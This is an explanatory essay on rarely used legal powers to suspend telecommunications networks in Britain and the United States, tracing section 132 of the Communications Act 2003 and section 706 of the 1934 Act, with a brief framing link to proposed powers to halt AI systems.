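# Unused powers to suspend telecommunications in democracies, and what they suggest about a power to halt AI

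## What a network suspension power is and when it counts as dormant

A network suspension power is a legal power to order a communications provider to stop or restrict a network or service. The provider may be a telephone company, a mobile operator, a broadband firm or an exchange where networks meet. Several democracies have this as a standing power, meaning that the government can use it in an emergency without a new law. In Britain, section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend a provider. In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio and wire facilities.

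These powers are almost never used. There is no known use of the British one. Presidents last invoked the American one during the Second World War. Elizabeth Goitein, who studies emergency law at the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, said in Michigan Public's radio interview *What Trump can do with emergency powers* (2025) that this was "when wire communications meant telephone calls or telegrams".

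Governments elsewhere often shut down networks. *Rising repression meets global resistance*, a report by the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners in the #KeepItOn coalition, counts 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Such counts include shutdowns by elected governments, such as India's, as well as autocratic ones, so democracy alone does not explain why Britain and the United States leave their powers unused. The reasons also matter for AI, because proposals in both countries in 2026 would give governments a standing power to halt AI systems.

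### Four features

How a suspension power works in practice depends on what triggers it, who decides to use it, who must obey, and what the decider can order.

The trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may use the power. Section 132 refers to threats to public safety, public health and national security. Under Section 706, a president can close radio stations in any proclaimed national emergency but must proclaim at least a threat of war before acting on wire networks, according to the Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018), a catalogue of American emergency statutes. Popular accounts tend to miss this difference. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat to shut down the internet?* gives "interest of the national security" as the condition for telephone and internet networks, which makes the power sound much easier to invoke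 than it is.

The decision to suspend a network may rest with a head of government, a minister, a regulator, a judge or a district official. According to Harding's *Could the UK Government shut down the web?*, British law in early 2011 gave the decision to the culture secretary, Jeremy Hunt, rather than the home or defence secretary.

Who must obey a suspension order depends on how the law defines a provider and on whether the order goes to one firm or to all. Providers with staff and equipment in a country have good reason to comply. After Egypt's government shut down networks in January 2011, Vodafone Egypt said that the authorities had a legal right to issue the order and that the company had to follow it.

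The decider can order a total cut or something less severe. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), lists several lesser measures, such as slowing connections until video becomes useless, holding mobile service at 2G speeds, and cutting mobile data while fixed lines stay up. Where most people go online only by phone, cutting mobile data alone takes most of the population offline.

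A government can also shut down a network without using a suspension power. OHCHR notes that governments often leave the legal basis of a shutdown unstated, and that some have cited articles 34 and 35 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a treaty, as sufficient authority. The number of shutdowns therefore does not show how often governments used a statute. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* reports that the coalition listed the United States among seven first-time offenders for that year, but the listing does not show that a president invoked section 706.

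### Neighbouring powers

Governments have other powers over communications, and some of them sit in the same statutes.

Suspension stops or degrades the service itself, while blocking a website stops traffic to one destination and leaves the network running. The distinction is harder to make when the blocked destination is a messaging app that half the country uses. OHCHR counts such blocks as shutdowns if they stop large numbers of people from communicating. That is a sensible way to measure harm, but it is too broad for determining whether ministers use a power to suspend providers.

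A priority power puts official calls ahead of everyone else's. The public may have to wait for a line, but the operator doesn't switch anything off. When a state jams communications, it transmits interference itself rather than ordering a provider to act. Seizure puts a network under government control, usually to keep it working.

Lawmakers have not always kept these powers separate. President Roosevelt's order of 10 December 1941, which the Brennan Center lists under section 706, covered the use, control and closing of radio stations as well as the priority of messages. If a source says only that a president "used" the power in wartime, readers can't tell which of these things the government did.

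### Five cases

A power is dormant if it is in force and legally usable but nobody has invoked it for decades, or ever. Dormant powers are easy to confuse with powers that are no longer in force or cannot legally be used.

- Used routinely: every June a provincial governor switches off mobile data on the mornings of the school-leaving exams, and publishes the order.
- Used rarely: a president closed one city's telephone exchanges during an attempted coup in 1988, and no successor has issued an order since.
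- Never used: a parliament passed a power in 2005, after a bombing in a neighbouring country. Eleven ministers have held it and none has signed anything.
- Used only in secret: a minister orders an operator to turn off the masts around a harbour for two hours during a raid. The law forbids the operator to mention it, and customers hear that there was a fault.
- Displaced by another law: a ministry wants a district offline. Its lawyers leave the emergency statute on the shelf and rely on a clause in the operators' licences.

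The power that nobody has used since 2005 is dormant. The one from 1988 is now dormant too, though it would have been odd to call it that in 1995. The harbour power is not dormant, but an outsider cannot distinguish it from a power that ministers have never used. The displaced statute is formally dormant, but its disuse is no guide to the government's willingness to close a network, because the government did close one.

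Statutes whose subject no longer exists form a separate category. The Brennan Center found at least four American emergency powers that events had made obsolete, including one over an island in the Panama Canal Zone that the United States no longer controls. No president could use these powers, but sections 132 and 706 are both still usable. According to the public record, the British power (section 132) has never been used, and the American one (section 706) has been used rarely, most recently about eighty years ago.

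### Why non-use is hard to prove

One documented order shows that a government has used a power, but showing that no order exists requires looking everywhere one might be, and governments control most of those places. OHCHR found that authorities often publish nothing about shutdowns, refuse to acknowledge them or deny having ordered them. Outsiders then have to document the disruption in network traffic and work out who caused it.

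Millions of people would notice a national shutdown within minutes, but a two-hour cut around one harbour might be mistaken for a fault. We can therefore be much more confident that no British minister has ever shut down a major network than that no minister has ever used section 132 at all.

The United States keeps better records of emergency powers than most countries. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president must publish each declaration of emergency and name the powers it will draw on. But Goitein (2024) told a Senate committee, in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, that more than twenty years ago the executive branch apparently stopped filing the spending reports the Act requires, except for emergencies that rely solely on the main economic sanctions law. She also described "presidential emergency action documents", secret papers that set out claims to emergency power.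 The public knows very little about them.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count an administrative document as a use of the power. In October 2001 an executive order delegated the section 706 powers to a committee on emergency communications. Because the order cites the statute, a quick search would turn it up as an invocation, but it did not close any communications facilities.

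### Why non-use need not mean failure

Goitein compares standby powers to an advance medical directive because Congress has to guess beforehand what a president might need in a crisis that moves too fast for legislation. Such a directive has not failed if it goes unused because the patient stayed well. The British government described section 132 similarly in 2011, when the department in charge told Harding that only "a very serious threat", such as a major cyber attack, would justify using it.

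If that is the real threshold, a long period without use is not very informative. Suppose emergencies that grave arrive at random, once in fifty years on average. A power that has stood for 23 years, as section 132 has, has about a 63% chance of never having met one. If they arrive once in ten years, the chance drops to about 10%, and the lack of use starts to need an explanation. How much the lack of use shows therefore depends on how one reads the trigger, because "any threat to public safety" happens all the time, while a catastrophic cyber attack may not have happened in Britain yet.

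The power may also work without anyone invoking it. An operator that knows a minister can compel it has a reason to agree when an official phones to ask. The record then shows a voluntary favour and no order. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because there would also be no orders on record if everyone had forgotten the power.

The people who have studied the American record most closely interpret it differently. In its guide, the Brennan Center treated the many unused statutes as a reason to ask whether the country needs them. In her testimony, Goitein gave more weight to presidential self-restraint. When a Michigan Public interviewer asked why earlier presidents had held back, she began, "if I knew the answer to that question", and then suggested that they had believed in democracy and the separation of powers. That may be right, but it is a guess about motives. Better evidence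 would come from cases where the conditions for using a power were plainly met and someone with authority considered an order, but no order followed.

### How often emergency powers go unused

Unused emergency powers appear to be common in the United States. The September 2019 version of the Brennan Center's guide lists 136 statutory powers that become available in a national emergency, 123 when the president declares one and 13 only when Congress does. The Center judged that 67% of them, or about 91, had apparently never been invoked.

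The list has since grown. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, put the number of powers that a presidential declaration unlocks at 137. Another common figure, 150, includes the 13 that need Congress, according to a description of a later edition of the Brennan Center guide. There has been no comparable update to the share never invoked. Goitein told the Senate in 2024 that it was "nearly 70%", but her footnote leads back to a 2018 article and the guide itself, so this is probably the old count. If the share has not changed, about 100 of the 150 have never been used.

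The researchers calculated the 67% by searching Westlaw, a legal database, for documents that cite each statute and checking whether any recorded an invocation. This method misses any use that isn't documented in Westlaw. For example, one statute on the list lets the government order that a patentable invention be kept secret, and the order can last longer during a national emergency. These orders do not appear in Westlaw, but 5,792 of them were in effect at the end of the 2018 fiscal year. The Brennan Center found them because the Patent and Trademark Office publishes totals, though it could not tell how many depended on an emergency. Other powers may also have been used without any record in Westlaw.

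As a measure of dormancy, the 67% figure has the opposite bias, because it covers only powers with no recorded use. It excludes Section 706 because that power was used in the 1940s. It also excludes a power to take over idle foreign merchant ships, for which the guide lists orders from 1941 and 1942 and nothing later. Both count as dormant under the definition used here, and including them would raise the share above 67%, though nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

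American emergency powers thus normally go unused, so the disuse of section 706 needs less explanation than it first seems to. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, though.

 

The list also includes a power for Coast Guard members to act as notaries and another to close the Fort McHenry monument. The disuse of provisions like these is weak evidence about a power to close the telephone network.

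Strict triggers cannot be the general reason these powers go unused. Of the 136 powers in the 2019 list, 96 required only that the president sign a declaration of emergency, and presidents do that often. Goitein counted 79 declarations between the Act's entry into force and May 2024, 72 of them wholly or mainly to impose economic sanctions. Presidents had used only six powers more than ten times, and had invoked the main sanctions law almost every year since 1977.

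A power can also be used again after a long period of disuse. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law outside the Brennan Center's list, lets a president detain and deport people born in enemy nations. Goitein recounts that presidents had used it during the War of 1812, during the First World War and after Pearl Harbor. In 2025, with no declared war, President Trump invoked it to deport Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador.

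## The British power to suspend networks and its record

No order under section 132 is known, so anyone studying what a suspension would involve has to work from the statute.

Parliament passed section 132 in 2003, in an Act that abolished individual licences for telephone and internet companies. Since then, a firm has been able to run a network in Britain without its own licence if it follows general conditions that Ofcom sets. A minister who wants to stop a firm therefore has no licence to revoke and must act on its general "entitlement" to operate, which is why the section is headed *Powers to require suspension or restriction of a provider's entitlement*. The government's online text of the *Communications Act 2003* (2003), current to 23 May 2026, shows no amendment to section 132 since it came into force.

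### From the minister to the operator

The minister must have "reasonable grounds for believing" that action is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. A court can therefore review whether the grounds were reasonable, as well as whether the minister was sincere. The other real limit is the word "necessary". Even a small threat to public safety can qualify, but a minister could not suspend a network over a burst water main, because nobody could reasonably think the suspension necessary. The minister does not have to declare an emergency, consult anyone, or get approval from a judge or Parliament.

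The "very serious threat" that the culture department described to Harding in 2011 is a much higher threshold than the Act sets. The department was answering a newspaper's questions weeks after Egypt and Libya had cut themselves off from the internet. Its answer shows how officials understood the power at the time, but it does not bind later ministers, and a court would start from the lower threshold in the Act.

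Harding thought the culture secretary held the power, because the culture department was then responsible for telecommunications. The Act refers only to "the Secretary of State". In British statutes this means any of the cabinet ministers who hold that title, so a home secretary or defence secretary could in principle also sign a direction.

The minister's direction goes to Ofcom and not to the company. Ofcom must comply, even if its own staff think the threat exaggerated. It has some say over the form, since it gives the company whatever direction it considers necessary to carry out the minister's instruction, but a detailed instruction would leave it little to decide. (Ofcom also has a power of its own to act fast, under the section headed *Power to deal with urgent cases*. That one depends on the company having broken a regulatory condition. Under section 132 the company may have done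 nothing wrong.)

Ofcom then directs the "relevant provider", which can be a company that runs a network, sells a service over somebody else's network, or supplies the facilities that networks depend on. The direction must specify which networks, services and facilities it covers. It can suspend the company's entitlement entirely or only for some services, or restrict it in stated ways, so Ofcom could stop mobile data without affecting voice calls.

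The direction takes effect when the company receives notice of it and lasts indefinitely, unless Ofcom specifies otherwise in the direction, for example by postponing the start. The Act sets no expiry or review date.

Ofcom may also attach conditions to protect the company's customers, including a requirement to compensate them for loss or damage and for "annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety". The Act makes the provider pay this compensation, though Peter Gradwell, who ran an internet company and spoke to Harding about the power, assumed that the government would have to. A company may therefore have to compensate its customers even when it was suspended for reasons outside its control.

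Ofcom has to hear from the company only after giving the direction. As soon as practicable, it must let the company make representations about the direction's effect and propose ways of "remedying the situation". Ofcom can then modify the terms without asking the minister. Under the section, the minister may also direct Ofcom to end the suspension, and Ofcom must again obey.

### Penalties and appeals

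A suspension under section 132 changes the company's legal position but does not switch off its equipment. The section does not let officials enter a building or disconnect a cable. Section 133 makes it an offence to go on providing a network or service while suspended, or to breach a restriction, punishable by a fine but not by prison. Fines are capped at a statutory maximum in a magistrates' court but not on conviction on indictment in a higher court. Ofcom may also suspend the operator's special rights to install and keep equipment on other people's land.

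If the company breaks one of the conditions, for example by not paying compensation that Ofcom ordered, anyone who suffers loss as a result can sue it. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to comply. Ofcom can also enforce the conditions as it would its ordinary rules. Section 133 gives customers no right to sue the minister or Ofcom for the suspension itself.

Anyone affected by the minister's decision may appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court that hears most disputes about telecommunications regulation. The culture department mentioned this appeal to Harding as a safeguard, along with the Human Rights Act, which any decision would have to respect. In 2011 the Tribunal would have decided the case on its merits, so it could have asked whether the minister was right. Since 31 July 2017, the *Communications Act 2003* has required it to apply the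 narrower principles of judicial review, under which judges ask mainly whether a decision was lawful, rational and fairly made.

Parliament did not make this change for some other ministerial directions to Ofcom under the Act, which companies can still appeal fully on the merits. A company can therefore now contest certain routine instructions more thoroughly than an order that closes it down. The Tribunal can quash a section 132 decision and send it back to the minister to decide again. A further appeal, on points of law only and with permission, goes to the Court of Appeal or, in Scotland, the Court of Session.

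### One operator, tonight

Suppose the security services tell the science secretary at seven one evening that intruders control a mobile operator's core network. The services expect the intruders to send false evacuation alerts to the operator's eight million customers before morning.

The secretary's lawyers first consider whether a direction is "necessary". If the operator could disable only the alert system in the next few hours, a suspension of the whole network would be hard to defend, and any direction may be hard to defend if the operator is willing to switch off voluntarily. Suppose the operator's engineers can't find the intruders and its board refuses to switch off the network. At half past eight the secretary signs a direction to Ofcom.

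Ofcom now has to write the second direction. It lists the operator's networks and decides what to do about the smaller phone brands that rent capacity on them. It sets the direction to take effect at midnight, so that the operator has time to text a warning to its customers, and makes sending the warning a condition. It leaves compensation for later. It notifies the operator at ten.

From midnight the operator commits an offence if it keeps the network running. It can appeal to the Tribunal, but an appeal does not lift the suspension, so the operator would also have to ask for an interim order. The next morning Ofcom hears from the operator, which offers to run voice calls on separate equipment that the intruders never reached. Ofcom modifies the direction to allow that. Four days later, after engineers have rebuilt the core network, the secretary directs Ofcom to revoke the rest of the direction.

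The process has taken a handful of documents and no vote. After the first night, the operator would have stayed suspended without further action by the secretary until Ofcom relaxed the terms, the secretary ended the suspension or a court quashed it.

### Emergency regulations as a second route

Harding also named the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a way to shut down the internet in Britain. Part 2 of that Act lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, which can contain almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Part 2 does not mention a power to suspend networks.

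For this purpose, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life, illness, and disruption of a communication system or of supplies of food, money or energy. Parliament evidently expected emergencies to disrupt networks, since one listed purpose of emergency regulations is to protect or restore them. But regulations may also protect life, prohibit specified activities and give ministers new functions. A government that thought a network was endangering lives could therefore write a regulation allowing a minister to close it.

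Three tests apply before anyone can make regulations. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen; the regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it; and the need must be urgent. Each provision must also be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency.

The second test makes Part 2 awkward to use for suspending a network, because ministers have to consider whether existing legislation would be enough. They can go ahead if relying on that legislation would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough. Since section 132 already exists, the government's lawyers would have to explain why it was too slow or too weak. That would be difficult if the target were one mobile operator. It would be easier if the government wanted to close hundreds of providers at once, or to combine a shutdown with a curfew and other measures unrelated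 to telecommunications.

| | Section 132 | Emergency regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Any secretary of state, through Ofcom | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long |
| Threat required | Any threat to public safety or health, or the interests of national security | Serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security |
| Duration | Indefinite by default | At most 30 days, though the government can make new regulations |
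| Parliament | No vote | Regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them unless both Houses approve |
| Heaviest penalty | A fine | Three months in prison |

Parliament must also meet if it is not sitting when the government makes emergency regulations, and the two Houses can amend or end them. The regulations cannot change the Human Rights Act, require military service or ban strikes, and the courts can strike them down.

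The broader power is therefore under much tighter political control. A minister who wants to close a single network has an obvious reason to prefer section 132, which involves no debate. Part 2 is no better documented in use than section 132, because no government is known to have made regulations under it, even during the pandemic, when ministers chose other laws.

### What ministers have told Parliament

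Section 390 of the *Communications Act 2003* requires the secretary of state to report regularly to Parliament on how he has carried out his functions under the Act. Each report after the first must cover twelve months. Giving Ofcom a direction under section 132 is one of those functions, so the report for any year in which he gives one ought to mention it. The duty to report has no exception for national security and no stated penalty.

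Ministers have published fourteen of these reports. The last five cover 29 December 2012 to 19 December 2025 without a gap, and none lists a section 132 direction. The first of the five, the *Tenth Report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2021), came from what was then the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and covers the period to 28 December 2020. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the other four, each titled *Communications Act 2003*, in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

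This absence is evidence only if the reports normally list similar decisions, and to some extent they do. The tenth report includes a September 2017 direction in which the home secretary, on grounds of national security and public safety, stopped Ofcom from lifting the licence requirement for certain phone gateways. The eleventh includes the notice that designated the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in the interests of national security, and a direction to 35 telecommunications companies about its equipment, both from October 2022. The officials compiling the reports evidently did not leave out items because they concerned security or because another department had signed them. However, these measures were already public when the reports came out, so they don't show that officials would have listed an order that the government was still trying to keep secret.

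The reporting has also been careless. The tenth report covers eight years because nobody had produced one since 2014, which DCMS called "an oversight". The department did not perform a yearly statutory duty for seven years, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone made it comply. The report also says that Tribunal rules from 2015 ended appeals on the merits, but Parliament made that change in the Digital Economy Act 2017.

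The twelfth report, which is supposed to cover 20 December 2022 to 19 December 2023, is worse because its table of ministerial functions repeats the previous report's table and has no entry from its own period. Later reports list the presentation of the preceding report to Parliament as a function, so by that standard the twelfth should at least have listed the presentation of the eleventh in July 2023. The table is therefore no evidence of whether ministers gave a section 132 direction that year.

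According to DSIT's thirteenth report, the term of the interim chair of S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster, was to end on 1 May 2025. The secretary of state appoints the chair, but neither that report nor the fourteenth lists a successor or an extension. The post may have been vacant, but an omission seems more likely. The fourteenth report also, by its own description, covers legislation relevant to three departments, those for science, culture and health. These do not include the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, the two departments most likely to want a network closed for security reasons.

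The reports for the earlier years are much weaker evidence. The UK government's *Third Report on the Secretary Of State's functions* (2007), *Fourth Report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2008) and *Fifth Report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2009) list only statutory instruments, which are secondary legislation such as the yearly rise in the television licence fee. A direction to Ofcom is not a statutory instrument, so if a minister had suspended a network in 2006, 2007 or 2008, a report compiled this way would not have shown it.

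Showing that the whole series mentions no use of section 132 would also require checking the first, second and sixth to ninth reports, which cover the years up to 2005 and from 2009 to 2012, including the London bombings and the riots of August 2011. The record supports a narrower claim, that for most of the period since the end of 2012, official lists that included other security directions contain none under section 132. For earlier years, the evidence that the power went unused is mainly that no operator, customer, journalist or minister is known to have described an order.

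A minister's direct answer on whether anyone has used the power would be better evidence than any of this, but no such parliamentary answer has come to light. Researchers could use freedom of information requests to ask DSIT, the Home Office and Ofcom separately, which would avoid the problem of who compiles the reports. If all three replied that they held no such direction, that would be fairly strong evidence that the power has not been used. A refusal would not mean much, because British law lets public bodies decline to confirm or deny that they hold information where national security requires it.

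A minister could have used section 132 without the public knowing, because the section does not require directions to be published. But it also gives no power to stop the company from talking about a direction, and a suspended operator would have every reason to complain. The order most likely to stay secret is therefore a small, local one that the operator agreed with. Even a noticeable disruption would not prove that section 132 had been used, since police had mobile access restricted around Aldgate on 7 July 2005 under a separate scheme.

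### The directions that stayed secret

British ministers have previously kept orders to telecommunications companies secret for a long time. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let the secretary of state direct a company to do or not do a particular thing in the interests of national security or foreign relations. Ministers had to lay each direction before Parliament unless they thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests. They could also forbid the company to reveal it.

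Governments used this power to make telephone companies hand over bulk records of their customers' communications to the Security Service (MI5) and to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The records showed who had contacted whom, and when, but not what they said. MI5 received them this way from 2005. The home secretary, Theresa May, first publicly disclosed the collection on 4 November 2015, when she introduced a draft surveillance bill in the House of Commons. In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled that the collection had breached the right to privacy while it remained secret.

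Section 94 directions about bulk data were in constant use in 2014, but a search of the parliamentary record that year would have found no trace of them. Section 132 could also have been used without appearing in the record, though two differences weaken the comparison. Parliament included an exception for secrecy in section 94 but not in section 390. A suspension would also interrupt customers' service, whereas their phones work as before when an operator copies its call records to MI5.

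Section 94 was also worded broadly enough to cover an instruction to stop providing a service, and for more than a decade after 2003 ministers could use either it or section 132. Unlike section 132, section 94 restricted disclosure and allowed the government to make grants to companies for losses they suffered by complying. A minister who wanted to shut down one network quietly for national security reasons would have had good cause to choose section 94, and the reports under section 390 would not have shown it, because they do not cover the 1984 Act.

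The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 repealed section 94 and divided its functions between warrants and notices. The agencies now need a bulk acquisition warrant to collect communications data. For other purposes, a secretary of state can give an operator a "national security notice", which requires it to take specified steps. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance decisions, must approve each warrant and each notice. A notice may require action to deal with a civil emergency, and the operator may not disclose that the notice exists without the minister's permission. It is unclear whether a notice could lawfully require an operator to suspend a service. If it could, a minister could still order a short, local suspension on security grounds without using section 132 and without the public learning of it.

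## The American president's power to close communications facilities

An American president must usually issue a public proclamation before closing communications facilities, whereas a British minister can have a network suspended without publishing the order.

The power comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The same provision is section 606 in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, which covers telecommunications. Congress also numbered it 606 in the Act itself until 1984, so older documents use that number. The section gives the president four powers, only two of which allow closures.

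### What each subsection allows

Under subsection (a), the president can order carriers to give priority to messages he or she considers essential to national defence, but only while the United States is engaged in a war. Carriers that obey are immune from penalties for favouring some customers over others.

Subsection (b) is meant to keep communications open. It makes it a crime in wartime to obstruct interstate or foreign communications by force or threats, and it allows the president to use the armed forces to prevent such obstruction. Congress left existing legal protections for labour unions in place.

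Subsection (c), which covers radio, lets the president suspend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the communications regulator, close any radio station and remove its equipment, or put the station under the control of a government department. He must proclaim a war, the threat of one, or a national emergency such as a public disaster, and must judge the action necessary for national security or defence. He may also act to preserve American neutrality, which on a natural reading requires no proclamation.

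Subsection (d) gives similar powers over wire facilities, but the president must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A hurricane or an epidemic could therefore justify closing a radio station but not a telephone exchange.

Jessica Rosenworcel explained this difference correctly in a speech while she was at the FCC, as reported in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. Others have confused the conditions. A student note in the Texas Law Review, *Not Like an Egyptian* (2011), cites subsection (c) for the power over wires. Reissman, in *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*, describes the priority power as available in "times of war or national emergency", though subsection (a) requires a war. A training page from FEMA, the government's disaster agency, *Section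 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, also attaches the emergency wording from subsection (c) to the priority power. A federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication § 47.213.0 Authority*, explicitly limits the government's use of the priority power to wartime.

The powers also last for different periods. The president may suspend radio rules for as long as he likes. His powers over wires expire six months after the war or threat of war ends, or earlier if both houses of Congress pass a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president for signature. Congress probably can no longer use such a resolution, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it cannot overrule the executive through measures that bypass the president. To end the powers early, Congress would now have to pass a law, by two-thirds majorities in both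 houses if the president vetoed it.

The government owes an owner "just compensation" when it uses or controls a facility, but the section doesn't require any when the government simply closes one. The owner of a closed facility would have to argue in court that the closure was a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment. When the government does owe compensation, the president decides the amount and Congress has to appropriate the money. An owner who rejects that amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more.

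Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order can be imprisoned for up to a year and fined up to $1,000, or $5,000 for a company. The maximum rises to 20 years and $20,000 for someone who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Congress set these fines in 1951 and has not updated them in the section, though general sentencing law now allows larger fines for most federal crimes. The prison terms matter more than the fines, and they differ from the British penalties, under which an executive who defies a section 132 suspension risks only a fine.

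### Radio and telephones in the First World War

The president's power over radio is older than commercial broadcasting. Under the Radio Act of 1912, as a note in the U.S. Code summarises it, a station's licence had to state that the president could close the station in time of war, public peril or disaster, or have the government use it in return for compensation. During the First World War, President Wilson used the Act to place all radio stations under the Navy, according to the law professor David Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*

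In April 1917, President Wilson imposed censorship on cable, telegraph and telephone lines by executive order. Congress had passed no law giving him this power over wires, so he relied on the Constitution and the declaration of war. A joint resolution of 16 July 1918 expressly authorized him to take over the lines. Six days later he signed a proclamation taking possession of every telegraph and telephone system in the country, effective at midnight on 31 July. He took the undersea cables on 2 November, nine days before the armistice.

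The proclamations ordering these takeovers, reprinted in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), put the postmaster general in charge but had the existing managers and staff keep running the systems as usual, in their own companies' names. The companies could also keep paying regular dividends. Wilson's wartime record therefore shows that a president was willing to control the telephone network, but it is little evidence of whether one would close it.

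### The Second World War orders

The authority over wires expired after the war. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the president emergency powers over radio but not over telephones or cables.

That gap mattered by June 1941, when Roosevelt had proclaimed an unlimited national emergency but the country was not yet at war. The government asked its lawyers whether it could control information leaving the United States. In *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941), Charles Fahy, the Justice Department's assistant solicitor general, replied that the president could take over the country's radio stations or, less drastically, stop particular messages that threatened national security or foreign policy. Fahy thought stopping messages was lawful even though the same Act barred the FCC from censoring radio.

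No statute gave the president equivalent power over cables, but Fahy believed the president could control cable messages as commander in chief if he thought this essential to protecting the armed forces, shipping or national security. Fahy still recommended legislation "to put the matter beyond doubt".

On 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt issued his order on radio stations and message priority. He exercised the radio powers through the Defense Communications Board, which he had created in 1940. Its five members were the chairman of the FCC, the communications chiefs of the Army and Navy, and an assistant secretary from each of the State and Treasury departments.

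The best-known wartime closure was of amateur radio. The FCC took amateurs off the air the day after Pearl Harbor, and they stayed off for most of the war. Because the FCC acted two days before Roosevelt's order, it may at first have been relying on its ordinary authority over licences rather than on the president's emergency power. Unlike Wilson, who had taken over radio, Roosevelt left commercial broadcasters in private hands, and they followed a voluntary censorship code.

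On 18 December the House committee recommended extending the power to wires. It argued that radio and wire circuits were often part of the same route, so a president who controlled only one could not control communications effectively. It also pointed out that the country had several thousand independent telephone companies, and that firms in other industries owned thousands of miles of private lines. In an emergency the government would not have time to negotiate with all of them.

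The committee did not doubt that the large companies would cooperate. It wrote that "no Government agency plans to take over and operate communication systems in general", but it wanted the president to be able to seize or close particular facilities quickly. This is good evidence that Congress saw the wire power as a backup to voluntary cooperation and did not expect a president to close the whole network.

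Congress enacted the extension on 26 January 1942, and on 6 March Roosevelt issued an order on the use, control and closing of wire facilities. The Defense Communications Board became the Board of War Communications that June. No general closure of the telephone network followed.

President Truman abolished the board and revoked the wartime orders on 24 February 1947. Congress then set 25 July 1947 as the end of the war and of the emergencies proclaimed in 1939 and 1941 for the purposes of this section of the law, so no later president could rely on them to close a station.

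### CONELRAD and the planning orders

In October 1951 Congress amended the radio power in subsection (c) to stop bomber crews from finding cities by steering towards their radio signals. The power had covered only radio "stations", and the amendment extended it to any device that transmits between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and could help someone navigate from more than five miles away. Under the amendment, the president could order a closure only if he considered it necessary for national security or defence. The version that the House committee printed in 1941 has no such requirement.

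On 10 December 1951 Truman delegated authority to the FCC to prepare for silencing radio in an attack. He had proclaimed a national emergency over the Korean War a year earlier, so the condition in subsection (c) was already met. The resulting plan was called CONELRAD, short for "control of electromagnetic radiation". In an alert, most radio and television stations would go off the air. The others would broadcast civil-defence information on 640 or 1240 kilohertz, taking turns so that no transmitter stayed on long enough to guide a bomber. The government rehearsed the plan in drills that interrupted normal broadcasting. It replaced CONELRAD in 1963, after long-range missiles had made radio navigation much less important to an attacker.

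The CONELRAD drills complicate the usual claim that presidents last used section 706 in the Second World War. The drills took stations off the air under a plan based on subsection (c), but the interruptions were short, the stations knew about them in advance, and no president ever activated the system for a real attack. The drills seem more like rehearsals than uses of the power, though someone who counts them as uses would date the last one to around 1960.

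| Subsection | What the president can do | Last known exercise |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Give official messages priority in wartime | Order of December 1941, revoked in 1947 |
| (b) | Use troops against obstruction in wartime | None known |
| (c) | Close or control radio stations | Order of December 1941, revoked in 1947; CONELRAD drills until about 1960 |
| (d) | Close or control wire facilities | Order of March 1942, revoked in 1947 |

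The entry for subsection (a) is the least certain because small priority arrangements are easy to miss. Matthew Conaty, a former FCC official who studies the priority power at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reissman that governments had used the power in "seemingly innocuous" ways since 1934. The dates for (c) and (d) are when orders made closures possible, so they do not show when officials last closed a particular facility.

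Later presidents issued orders about who would exercise the powers in a future war. Truman's 1951 delegation lasted until 1969, and a 1957 order on telecommunications planning lasted until 1978. Today, the director of the White House science office can exercise the powers in subsections (a) and (c), and those over wires, but only after the president has made the necessary proclamations and findings.

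The planning rules were evidently written with nuclear war in mind. One rule, reproduced by FindLaw, puts the director in charge of "the allocation and use of surviving resources". Another, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a wartime emergency as any event that allows the president to use section 706.

### Does the power reach the internet?

No court has decided whether a president could use section 706 to close parts of the internet. The answer depends partly on the phrase "any facility or station for wire communication", which Congress wrote in 1942 for telephones, telegraphs and cables.

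The Act defines wire communication broadly. As printed in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934), the definition covers the transmission of signals of all kinds "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", along with the equipment and services incidental to that transmission, such as those for the "receipt, forwarding, and delivery of communications". A fibre-optic cable seems to qualify as a "like connection". A router, which receives and forwards packets of data, fits the definition about as well as a telephone switchboard does.

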